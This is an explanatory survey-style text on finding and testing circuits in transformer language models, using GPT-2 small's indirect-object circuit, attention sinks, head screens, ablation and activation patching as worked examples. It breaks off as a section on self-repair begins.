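# Identifying, Naming and Generalising Circuits in Transformer Language Models

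## Attention heads, circuits and the parts of a circuit claim

A circuit is a set of parts inside a trained neural network, with the connections between them, that together carry out a particular behaviour. The search for circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a network does by examining its internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reserves the word "mechanistic" for work that both looks inside the network and intervenes there, since observation alone yields only correlations. Much of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. Every published circuit is a claim about such a network, and the researchers may have picked out the wrong parts, or found the right parts and misdescribed what they do.

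The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" recurs throughout the literature. An English speaker continues it with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, arrives at the same answer. They call the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

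### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The Mary and John prompt has fourteen tokens, counting the comma. At each token position, the model holds a list of numbers called the residual stream, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. The list starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer then computes something from the list and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them removes it.

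Transformers alternate attention layers with MLP layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads (twelve per layer in GPT-2 small), each of which carries information from one position to another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a small network of units called neurons that transforms the information at each position separately. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a head can use only the information present at earlier positions at its own depth, not anything that higher layers compute there.

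After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

The usual measure of success on the Mary and John prompt is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked example for a software library that researchers use to inspect models, prints GPT-2 small's logits for a near twin of the prompt in which John gives away a bottle of milk. The calculation is short:

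logit(Mary) − logit(John) = 18.09 − 15.35 = 2.74

Since e^2.74 is about 15.5, the model makes Mary roughly fifteen times as probable as John. The printed probabilities, 70.07% and 4.54%, give about the same ratio.

The logit difference isolates the model's choice between the two names. Mary's probability also depends on how likely the model is to predict a name at all. On the same prompt, the model gives "the" a probability of 4.67%, slightly more than John. The logit difference does, however, include any constant preference for one name. In GPT-2 small, a constant term favours John over Mary by about one logit whatever the sentence. TransformerLens therefore runs each sentence twice, with the names' roles swapped, and averages the results. The two results can differ a lot. In a sentence about Dan and Sid, the logit difference is 1.72 when Dan is the right answer and 5.28 when Sid is. Over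 100,000 generated sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56. The right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time, although its average probability was only 49%.

### The two halves of an attention head

Elhage and colleagues describe an attention head's computation in three steps. First, the head computes a value vⱼ = V xⱼ at every position j, where xⱼ is the residual stream at that position and V is a matrix of learned weights. Second, it takes a weighted sum of these values for its current position i, rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ. The weights Aᵢⱼ add up to one and make up the attention pattern. Third, it multiplies the sum by an output matrix O and adds the product, O rᵢ, to the residual stream at position i.

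The attention weights come from a separate calculation. Position i supplies a query, Q xᵢ, and every position j it can attend to supplies a key, K xⱼ. The dot product of query and key is a score, and the softmax of the scores gives the attention pattern. Q and K therefore determine where the head attends, while V and O determine what it reads from there and what it writes. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

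A toy head with invented numbers illustrates the division. For simplicity, suppose there are only two positions, "Mary" and the final "to". The residual stream has four entries at each position, which stand for "this token is a name", "Mary", "John" and "a name should come next". It holds (1, 1, 0, 0) at "Mary" and (0, 0, 0, 1) at "to".

- The QK half: the query is three times the fourth entry, and the key is the first entry. Seen from "to", the score for "Mary" is 3 × 1 = 3 and the score for "to" itself is 3 × 0 = 0. The softmax puts e³ / (e³ + e⁰) = 20.1 / 21.1 = 0.95 of the attention on "Mary" and 0.05 on "to".
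- The OV half: the value consists of the second and third entries, (1, 0) at "Mary" and (0, 0) at "to", so the weighted sum is (0.95, 0). The output matrix doubles it and adds it to the same two entries at "to", which now holds (0, 1.9, 0, 1).

If the second entry gives Mary's logit and the third gives John's, the head has moved the logit difference from 0 to 1.9. If the output matrix multiplied by minus two instead, the head would attend exactly as before, but the logit difference would be −1.9.

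In a model with a single attention layer and no MLPs, researchers can multiply out each half of a head into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table shows how strongly each token attends to each other token, and the OV table shows how attending to a token changes the logit of every possible next token. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) bases its analysis of very small models on these two tables. The tables are exact but unwieldy, since a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives each one about 2.5 billion entries. They also show a limitation that Elhage and colleagues often saw in one-layer models. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the QK half can only make "in" and "at" attend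 to "keep", and the OV half promotes both "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep".

In a model with two or more attention layers, a later head reads a residual stream that earlier heads have already added to, so an earlier head can alter the later head's queries, keys or values. The induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before, depends on such a link between layers. Describing one head is therefore rarely enough to explain a behaviour, so researchers also study the connections between heads.

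### The model as a graph

Since all layers add to the same stream, any component can feed any later component directly. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the resulting computation graph, in which the components are nodes and an edge joins two of them wherever the output of one can contribute to the input of the other. The number of edges grows quickly as nodes are added. In a model with two attention layers and two MLP layers, where each layer is one node, the first layer receives one input (the token encoding), the next three receive two, three and four, and the final output receives five. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts 15 edges for this model, and 23 once queries and keys become separate nodes.

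*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) states the usual definition of a circuit formally. It treats the model as a graph G = (N, E), with components N and connections E, and defines a circuit as a subgraph C that is responsible for a specific behaviour.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "circuit" in *Zoom In* for networks that classify images. The nodes of their circuits were features, meaning properties of the input that the network responds to, and the edges were the learned weights between features in adjacent layers. In the vision model InceptionV1, they found units that respond to curves at a particular angle. The weights leading into such a unit from simpler curve detectors were laid out along a curve, so the weights showed how the unit detected curves. Elhage and colleagues extended this work to transformers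 in 2021, beginning with models of at most two layers and no MLPs. A year later, Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small using whole attention heads as nodes, and noted that this was a coarser notion of circuit than the original.

The precise definition of a circuit still varies from paper to paper, as *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) notes, and some of the differences matter. Wang and colleagues require the subgraph to be "responsible for" the behaviour, whereas *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) requires it to be sparse and "sufficient to reproduce" the behaviour. Sufficiency is the weaker condition, because a subgraph might produce the answer when everything else is switched off, yet not be the part that produces it when the whole model runs. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) departs further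 by assigning every edge a number instead of classifying it as in or out. The QK and OV "circuits" are not circuits in any of these senses, because every head has both by construction, whatever the model does with them.

### Features, algorithms and lists of heads

Three related concepts are easy to confuse with a circuit. The first is a feature, a single property that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or of a particular name. The network usually represents a feature as a direction in its activation space. A feature can be a node in a circuit, but identifying one does not explain how the network computes anything until someone traces its inputs and its effects on later computation.

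An algorithm is a procedure stated without reference to the network. Wang and colleagues give a three-step algorithm for the Mary and John prompt: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. More than one circuit could carry it out, and TransformerLens describes two candidates. The model might gather all the names at the final position and then have an MLP layer delete the repeated one, or it might keep a head from attending to the repeated name. Both circuits would output "Mary", so only examining the components could show that GPT-2 small works in the second way.

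Confusing circuits with lists of important heads is harder to avoid, because some papers come close to treating them as the same thing. Li and Subramani, for instance, identify a circuit with its set of nodes and let it inherit the relevant edges from the full graph. This is reasonable for comparing circuits across tasks, but a list of nodes doesn't show whether one head feeds another or both write to the output independently. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) extracted circuits from an ordinary transformer and from a version with 75% of its weights held at zero, both trained to predict steps in simple logical proofs. The two models seemed to share much of a circuit when compared by their selected heads, but the overlap between groups of connections was low, in some cases close to that of a random selection. Many heads also had tied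 scores, and when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, most of the apparent overlap in heads disappeared.

### The five parts of a circuit claim

The best-known result on the Mary and John prompt might be stated in full like this: in GPT-2 small, on sentences with two names built from 15 templates, 26 attention heads and their connections account for most of the model's preference for the name that occurs once. They do this by detecting the repeated name and reducing later heads' attention to it. This statement has five parts, and each can be wrong even if the others are right.

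The first part of a circuit claim is the components. Their number depends on the unit of analysis. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 components if each head and each whole MLP layer counts as one, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if each MLP neuron does. It also matters which components the researchers left out of the search. Wang and colleagues searched only among attention heads and kept the MLP layers running throughout. When they ablated all the MLP layers after the first (replaced their outputs with uninformative values), the model could no longer do the task. So the 26 heads are the attention part of an explanation, and they rely on MLP layers whose role nobody had yet described.

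The next part of a circuit claim is the behaviour. Rai and colleagues point out that a "task" is a human concept with no formal specification, and that in practice researchers use a dataset and a measure in its place. If the measure is the logit difference, the behaviour is a preference between two names. Expecting a name after "gave a drink to" is a different behaviour, and may well involve other components.

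Isolating a subgraph does not explain what its parts do, so describing them is a separate piece of work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which automates the search for circuits, treats a circuit as found once the subgraph is isolated, and describes forming and testing hypotheses about each node's function as a later step. Even with evidence that 26 heads suffice for the answer, researchers need separate experiments to establish that some of them detect repeated names.

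Strictly, a circuit claim covers only the set of inputs from which the researchers drew their test sentences. Wang and colleagues filled their templates with random places, objects and single-token names, and in every sentence the repeated person gives something to the other. Their claim doesn't cover passive sentences or sentences with three people until someone tests them.

The last part of a circuit claim is the set of models it covers. The evidence for the 26 heads comes from one trained network. A larger GPT-2 is a different network, and so is a second GPT-2 small trained from different starting weights, in which the head with a given number may not do the same job. Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, but they called the proposal speculative and their evidence for it anecdotal.

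## What an attention pattern shows about a head

On sentences like the Mary and John prompt, three heads in the late layers of GPT-2 small attend from the final "to" mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. The obvious inference is that they use the name to produce the answer. Wang and colleagues, who call them name-mover heads, showed by experiment that they do. The pattern could not have shown this alone, because getting from "this head attends to X" to "this head uses X for the task" takes three premises:

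- The position of X holds the information that its token suggests.
- The head writes something substantial from that position.
- Later components use what the head writes, and use it for this task.

Published cases exist in which each of these is false.

### What the attended position holds

Researchers usually label an attention pattern with the words of the prompt, but a head reads the residual stream at each word's position, and heads in earlier layers may have added information from other positions.

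On the Mary and John prompt, four heads that Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads (S for subject) lower the name movers' attention to the repeated name. From the final "to" they attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They pick up the name there, as the attention pattern suggests, but they also pick up the position of the *first* "John", which earlier heads have copied there. The position has the greater effect. Wang and colleagues replaced the earlier heads' output with their output on sentences that gave a different position signal. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they intervened on the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the names but kept the positions, it fell by less than 8% as much.

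Two of those earlier heads have an even more misleading pattern. They attend from the second "John" to "went", although the verb has nothing to do with the task. They do this because a still earlier head has recorded, at the position of "went", that the first "John" came just before it.

### How much the head writes

A head's output at position i is a sum, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ O V xⱼ, with one term for each position j. As Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out, the size of a term depends on both the weight Aᵢⱼ and the length of the vector O V xⱼ. An attention pattern shows only the weights. Suppose that a head gives "When" a weight of 0.90 and "Mary" a weight of 0.10, and that the two vectors have lengths 0.1 and 4:

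- "When" contributes 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09.
- "Mary" contributes 0.10 × 4 = 0.40.

"Mary" gets a ninth of the attention and contributes more than four times as much. Such differences occur in real models. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that in GPT-2, tokens with little attention can have much longer value vectors than tokens with a lot.

Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Many of its heads attend heavily to a separator token that marks the end of a passage, and earlier researchers were puzzled that changing those attention weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that attention weight and vector length were negatively correlated for the separator (−0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens). Its vector tended to be shorter when it received more attention, so the two largely cancelled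 out.

In GPT-2 and its successors, the first position of the text plays a similar role. Researchers call it an attention sink, a position that draws a large share of attention regardless of the text. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. In layers 4 to 11 of 12, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. Erasing the identity of the first token left the figure at 56%. Replacing the first position's positional encoding (the vector that marks a token's place in the text) with that of the second position cut it to under 2%. So in this model the sink depends on the position and not on the word. Some other architectures lack at least one of the components GPT-2 needs to produce its sink, so they must produce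 theirs differently.

A common explanation is that attention weights have to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to read must still attend somewhere. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this. When models were trained with an extra key that heads could attend to but that carried no value, the sink moved from the first token to that key, and the models performed about as well as before. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured value vectors in five open-weight models and found that the sink's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as others in the same head. A head that attends almost entirely to such a position barely changes the residual stream.

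A head with a sink pattern is not necessarily idle. Mudarisov and colleagues also found that the sink's short vector points slightly against the others, so it isn't noise around zero. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that in Pythia, a family of open research models, many of the heads with the largest ablation effects were sinks, especially early in training. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent argument that in models that also process images, the sink carries information about the whole input.

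### What later components do with the output

Even a long vector from the right position may not help the model answer. GPT-2 small has two heads, which Wang and colleagues call negative name movers, that attend to the names much as the name movers do but push the answer in the opposite direction. Their attention patterns would not distinguish them from the name movers.

The two kinds of head differ in their OV matrices. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, applied a head's OV matrix as if the head attended only to that position, and converted the result into logits. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they flipped the sign of the OV matrix and found the name in the top five 98% of the time,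 compared with 12% for an average head. This test shows only what a head would write if it attended to a name. Researchers have to intervene on the head's output to find out whether the rest of the model uses it.

### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were asking whether attention explains a model's output before circuit research began. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers, most of them recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They compared each word's attention weight with two measures of its importance: how strongly the output responded to a small change in the word, and how much the output changed when they deleted the word. On film reviews, the rank correlations averaged about 0.37 and 0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also replaced the attention weights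 while holding the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the replaced weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would attend that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the original false. They therefore trained whole models to attend differently while giving the same predictions, and succeeded, though the patterns differed less than Jain and Wallace's had. They then gave the weights to a simple classifier that processed each word in isolation. The results showed that the original weights carried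 information about which words mattered. On film reviews, the classifier scored 0.905 (F1, a measure of accuracy) with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they too warned against inferring a single faithful explanation from the weights. One of Jain and Wallace's results also bears on what an attended position holds, because the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that doesn't mix information between words. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the dispute was based largely on classifiers rather than models that generate text. Its lasting effect was on method, and *Interpreting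 Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes such findings as a direct motive for ablation.

### How a screen picks candidate heads

Attention patterns remain useful because they take little compute to collect. One run over a set of prompts gives the patterns of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, whereas ablating the heads one at a time takes 144 further runs. Researchers therefore often begin with a screen, a score they use to pick candidate heads before any causal test.

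To find heads of a supposed kind, researchers choose the position where the model must answer and the position such a head should attend to. They average each head's attention from the first to the second over many prompts, divide by a baseline, and keep the heads that score above a threshold or the few that score highest. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) gives a general formula in which the baseline is 1/(T − k), for a text of T tokens with k target positions. A head that puts a weight of 0.2 on one target in a 256-token text would score 0.2 × 255 = 51, just over the threshold of 50 for induction heads. The formula cannot give more than 255 for such a text, yet the paper reports scores in the millions for some heads. Presumably the actual baseline was the head's measured attention to other positions, which can be close to zero. If so, a huge score may reflect low attention elsewhere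 more than high attention to the target.

The screen for name movers compares the two names directly:

selectivity = (mean attention from the final position to the right name) / (mean attention to the wrong name, at whichever of its two mentions gets more)

A head that gives 4% of its attention to "Mary", 0.5% to each "John" and nearly all the rest to the first token scores 0.04 / 0.005 = 8 on the name-mover formula. The corresponding test for S-inhibition heads requires at least 10% attention to the wrong name, but the name-mover formula has no minimum.

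### The same screens in three models

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested how well such screens predict causal effects in three models with about one billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of 64 subnetworks, so only about one billion of its seven billion parameters are active at a time.

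There were four tasks. One was the Mary and John task. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The successor task asks for the next item in a series of days, months or numbers. In variable binding, the model reads where two people live and must then complete "Mary lives in". For each task and model, Xu took the five heads that scored highest on the task's screen, replaced their outputs with the average over the batch of prompts, and measured the change in accuracy, meaning how often the right token came top. As a control, Xu did the same with ten random draws of five other heads from the same layers. (A later study of GPT-2 small, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), used 1,000 draws.)

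The table gives the changes in percentage points, with the mean and standard deviation of the random draws in brackets.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |
| Greater-than | −69 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −1 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −5 (0.0 ± 0.1) |
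| Successor | −38 (−21.0 ± 29.5) | −81 (−57.5 ± 18.1) | −2 (−21.3 ± 31.7) |

In all three models, the name-mover heads attend to the right name more than to the wrong one. Ablating them cut OLMoE's accuracy by 18 points, far outside the range of the random draws, but raised Pythia's by 7. That rise is only about one standard deviation above the average of the random draws, so it is weak evidence that the heads hurt accuracy, but it is surprising that accuracy didn't fall. Xu's explanation is that earlier layers have already computed the answer by the time these heads attend to the name. In Pythia, ablating heads that attend to the preceding token cut accuracy by 82 points.

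Still, Pythia's name-mover heads probably matter once the S-inhibition heads are gone. When Xu ablated both groups together, accuracy fell by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition heads alone. The logit difference went from +4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name now had the higher logit. However, Xu gives no random control for this larger group of ten heads.

The OLMoE result also needs careful interpretation, because even before any ablation, the model's top token was not a name on about 41% of the prompts. A drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the top token was a name less often, rather than that the model chose the wrong name. Conversely, ablating the S-inhibition heads left OLMoE's accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

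Xu sorts the outcomes of a screen into five categories:

- Primary cause: ablating the heads has the largest effect of any screen for that model and task, at least three times that of random heads.
- Secondary cause: the effect is substantial and at least three times that of random heads, but another screen's is larger.
- Correlate: the heads attend as expected, but ablating them does little or no damage.
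- Interferer: the model does better without the heads, including when Xu ablates them one at a time.
- Null: the effect is within about one standard deviation of the random draws.

The categories usefully list what can happen, but the boundaries between them are imprecise. Xu calls Pythia's name movers a correlate, though they come close to meeting the definition of a null. OLMo's name movers count as a secondary cause, though their effect is 1.8 times that of random heads rather than three times. The only clear interferers are five Pythia heads on variable binding. Ablating all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and ablating each one alone also raised it.

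Four of those five are sinks by Xu's general classification, including the head with the highest name-mover score in Pythia. When Xu excluded sinks from the screen, the top five consisted of the one remaining head and four new ones. This group did support the task, since ablating it lowered performance by 16 points. The same filter failed in OLMo, where all five candidates were sinks. Three of them helped the model when Xu tested them individually, and the replacements had almost no effect. Xu therefore recommends ablating every candidate separately.

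Xu also concludes that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share the same primary screen with a similar effect. This seems too strong, because on variable binding, heads that attend to the preceding token mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE. Ablating them lowered performance by 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE.

The random control works badly for heads in the earliest layers, as Xu acknowledges. All five of OLMo's successor heads are in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads severely damages the model. Removing randomly drawn heads lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average. OLMo started at 80.5%, so even a complete loss of accuracy would be only 1.4 times as large, which is the ratio the screened heads produced. The comparison could not have reached Xu's threshold of three.

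Xu left GPT-2 small out of the comparison on the premise, probably mistaken, that it cannot do the Mary and John task. Xu reported 13% accuracy and a preference for the right name on only 57% of prompts, but Wang and colleagues found that preference 99.3% of the time. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, measured 79.7% accuracy on 300 prompts, with most failures on sentences about "the keys". Xu probably tested a different network, since "GPT-2 124M" in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* is a model of the same size that someone else trained on other data. This doesn't affect the results for the three larger models, but the study lost its best check. GPT-2 small is the only model in which other researchers had already identified the name movers by intervention, so Xu could have tested whether the screen finds them.

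### What a pattern is good for

Attention patterns are a reasonable way to choose which heads to test. In a small model that Xu trained to recall a code word, ablating the four first-layer heads that attended most to the word cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating four others from that layer did no harm. Patterns tend to be more reliable for identifying which broad kinds of position matter than which particular positions do. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a model that reads a numbered list of coefficients from number theory. The model's attention correctly indicated that prime-numbered positions matter. But position 31, which had the largest effect when the researchers patched it, received almost no attention, and position 11, one of the two most attended, was not among the ten most important.

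An attention pattern can also rule out some descriptions of a head without any intervention. Earlier work describes successor heads as attending to the current item and turning it into the next one. Pythia's top candidate on the successor screen gives 91% of its attention to the preceding token and only 7% to the current one, so that description is wrong about where this head attends, whatever ablation may show about its importance. A similar mismatch led Wang and colleagues to look for more heads. The S-inhibition heads passed on the position of the first "John" but hardly attended to it, so other heads had to be supplying that information.

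## What ablating or patching a component shows

To find out whether a model uses a head's output, researchers change that output during a run and see what happens to the answer. Ablation replaces the output with a value that lacks the information of interest, and activation patching replaces it with the same head's output on a second prompt. What the experiment shows depends on the replacement value, the prompts and the measure of success.

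### Three kinds of ablation

Zero ablation sets a component's output to a vector of zeros to test how the model behaves when the component adds nothing to the residual stream. However, later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and removing that constant can disrupt them regardless of the prompt. Wang and colleagues suspected this when zero ablation gave them noisy results on the Mary and John task.

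Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. It measures how much the model depends on the part of the output that varies across the set, because the average preserves whatever is constant. In every Mary and John sentence one name occurs twice, so an average over those sentences would preserve the signal that a name has been repeated, which the circuit uses. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They averaged separately for each template to preserve information about grammar.

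Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, usually one drawn at random. It tests whether the model needs what the component computed on this particular prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports the objection that zeros and averages may be far from any output the component could produce. Resampling avoids this problem by inserting a value that the component does produce. But the results are noisy because each draw brings in information from an unrelated prompt. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 replacement prompts per ablation because the effect varied so much from one prompt to the next.

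### Patching in both directions

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend choosing the second prompt deliberately, so that it differs from the first in a known respect. For the running example, the pair could be:

- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- Corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

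Suppose that the logit of Mary minus the logit of John is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A researcher can then test a name-mover head in two directions:

- Noising: run the corrupted prompt and save the head's output at the final "to". Then run the clean prompt, overwrite the head's output at "to" with the saved vector, and let the later layers compute as usual. If the logit difference falls from +3 to +1.8, the patch has covered 1.2 / 6 = 20% of the distance between the two runs.
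- Denoising: save the output from the clean run and insert it into the corrupted run. If the logit difference rises from −3 to −1.5, the patch has recovered 1.5 / 6 = 25% of the distance.

Noising tests whether a component's clean value is necessary to maintain the answer, while denoising tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the answer. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, offers both and suggests zero ablation when no contrasting pair exists.

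Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts above call for a name, so a head that raises the probability of names in general writes much the same thing in both runs, and patching it changes almost nothing. The choice of pair therefore determines what a researcher can find. Wang and colleagues used different pairs to measure the S-inhibition heads' name and position signals separately. The logit difference was 3.55 before they patched all four heads at once. Outputs from sentences with other names in the same positions lowered it to 2.45. Outputs from sentences with the first two names in the opposite order lowered it to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit.

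### Patching a single path

Ordinary patching lets the new output affect every later layer. If the answer changes, the head may have written to the logits directly or altered what some later head did. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates one route. To test whether an S-inhibition head works by changing the name movers' queries, they would proceed as follows:

1. Run the Mary and John prompt and a version with three unrelated names, and save every head's output from both.
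2. Run the Mary and John prompt again with the S-inhibition head's output taken from the other version. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLP layers recompute.
3. Record the queries that the name movers would compute at the final "to" in this run.
4. Run the Mary and John prompt once more. This time, change only the name movers' queries, using the recorded values, and let everything after them recompute.
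5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unedited model, and average over many pairs of prompts (Wang and colleagues used more than 200).

The other heads stay fixed in step 2, so the S-inhibition head can affect the name movers only directly or through MLP layers. When Wang and colleagues patched these paths for all four S-inhibition heads together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

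Path patching also distinguishes two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot. A head might affect the answer only through a later head, or it might write to the output directly while the later head strengthens or weakens the same signal. Patching the direct path from the first head to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement.

### Necessary and sufficient heads

Two toy models with invented numbers show that a component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, and vice versa. Each model has two heads, A and B, and a logit difference between the right and wrong names of either 4 or 0. In the first model, the difference is 4 if at least one head has its clean output, whereas in the second it is 4 only if both do.

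| Intervention | Logit difference, either head suffices | Logit difference, both heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, no edit | 4 | 4 |
| Clean run, A ablated | 4 | 0 |
| Clean run, B ablated | 4 | 0 |
| Clean run, both ablated | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, A restored | 4 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, B restored | 4 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, both restored | 4 | 4 |

When either head suffices, ablating one at a time has no effect, although the pair contributes 4 logits. When both are needed, ablating either one removes all 4 logits, so the single effects add up to 8, twice what the pair contributes. Ablating both together gives the correct total of 4 in both models, but doesn't distinguish between them. A researcher has to compare single and joint ablations to see how the heads combine. Restoring one head at a time has the opposite problem from ablating one at a time, because it identifies both heads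 when either suffices but misses both when both are needed.

Denoising can show that a component is sufficient, meaning that its clean value is enough to restore the answer, even if the component needs others to compute that value. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary. Yet denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already reflects the information the head copied.

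### Why a drop in accuracy shows little by itself

Accuracy can fall without any change in the behaviour under study. On the bottle-of-milk version of the prompt, GPT-2 small makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "the". If an ablation lowered the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 3 each and left the others unchanged, the probability of "Mary" relative to "the" would fall by a factor of e³, about 20, making "the" more probable than "Mary". Accuracy on this prompt would drop from 100% to zero, but the logit difference between the two names would not change. Accuracy can also hold steady while the logit difference falls, as happened with OLMoE's S-inhibition heads.

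The edit can also do damage unrelated to the task. Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that an ablated model may contain a combination of activations that no input could produce and that its training did not prepare it for. The amount of damage depends partly on the replacement value. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite earlier evidence that switching the kind of ablation can change which circuit-finding method scores best.

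Researchers compare ablating selected heads with ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, to separate the selected heads' particular contribution from general damage. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, made this comparison in Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They selected the 1% of heads that attended most strongly to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, which is how induction heads attend, and replaced those heads' outputs with their averages over ordinary English text. One of their tasks was to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random.

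With ten labelled examples in the prompt, ablating the chosen heads reduced accuracy from 91.3% to 59.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating random heads from the same layers reduced it only to 85.9%. So general damage of this size might explain about 5 of the 32 points lost, and the choice of heads accounts for the rest. With five examples, the unedited model scored 67.3%, compared with 61.9% after ablating the chosen heads and 64.9% after ablating random ones. The chosen heads look much less important there, partly because the model had less accuracy to lose.

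Crosbie and Shutova also kept the heads but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed earlier matches. With ten examples, accuracy fell to 65.3%, nearly as far as when they ablated the heads entirely. This links most of the drop to that attention pattern, which ablation alone could not do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends similar checks for patching, including control patches of unrelated states and tests on prompts not used in the search.

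### The discovery of self-repair

Random controls guard against overestimating a component's importance. Researchers can also underestimate it when other components compensate for the one they ablate, an effect called self-repair.

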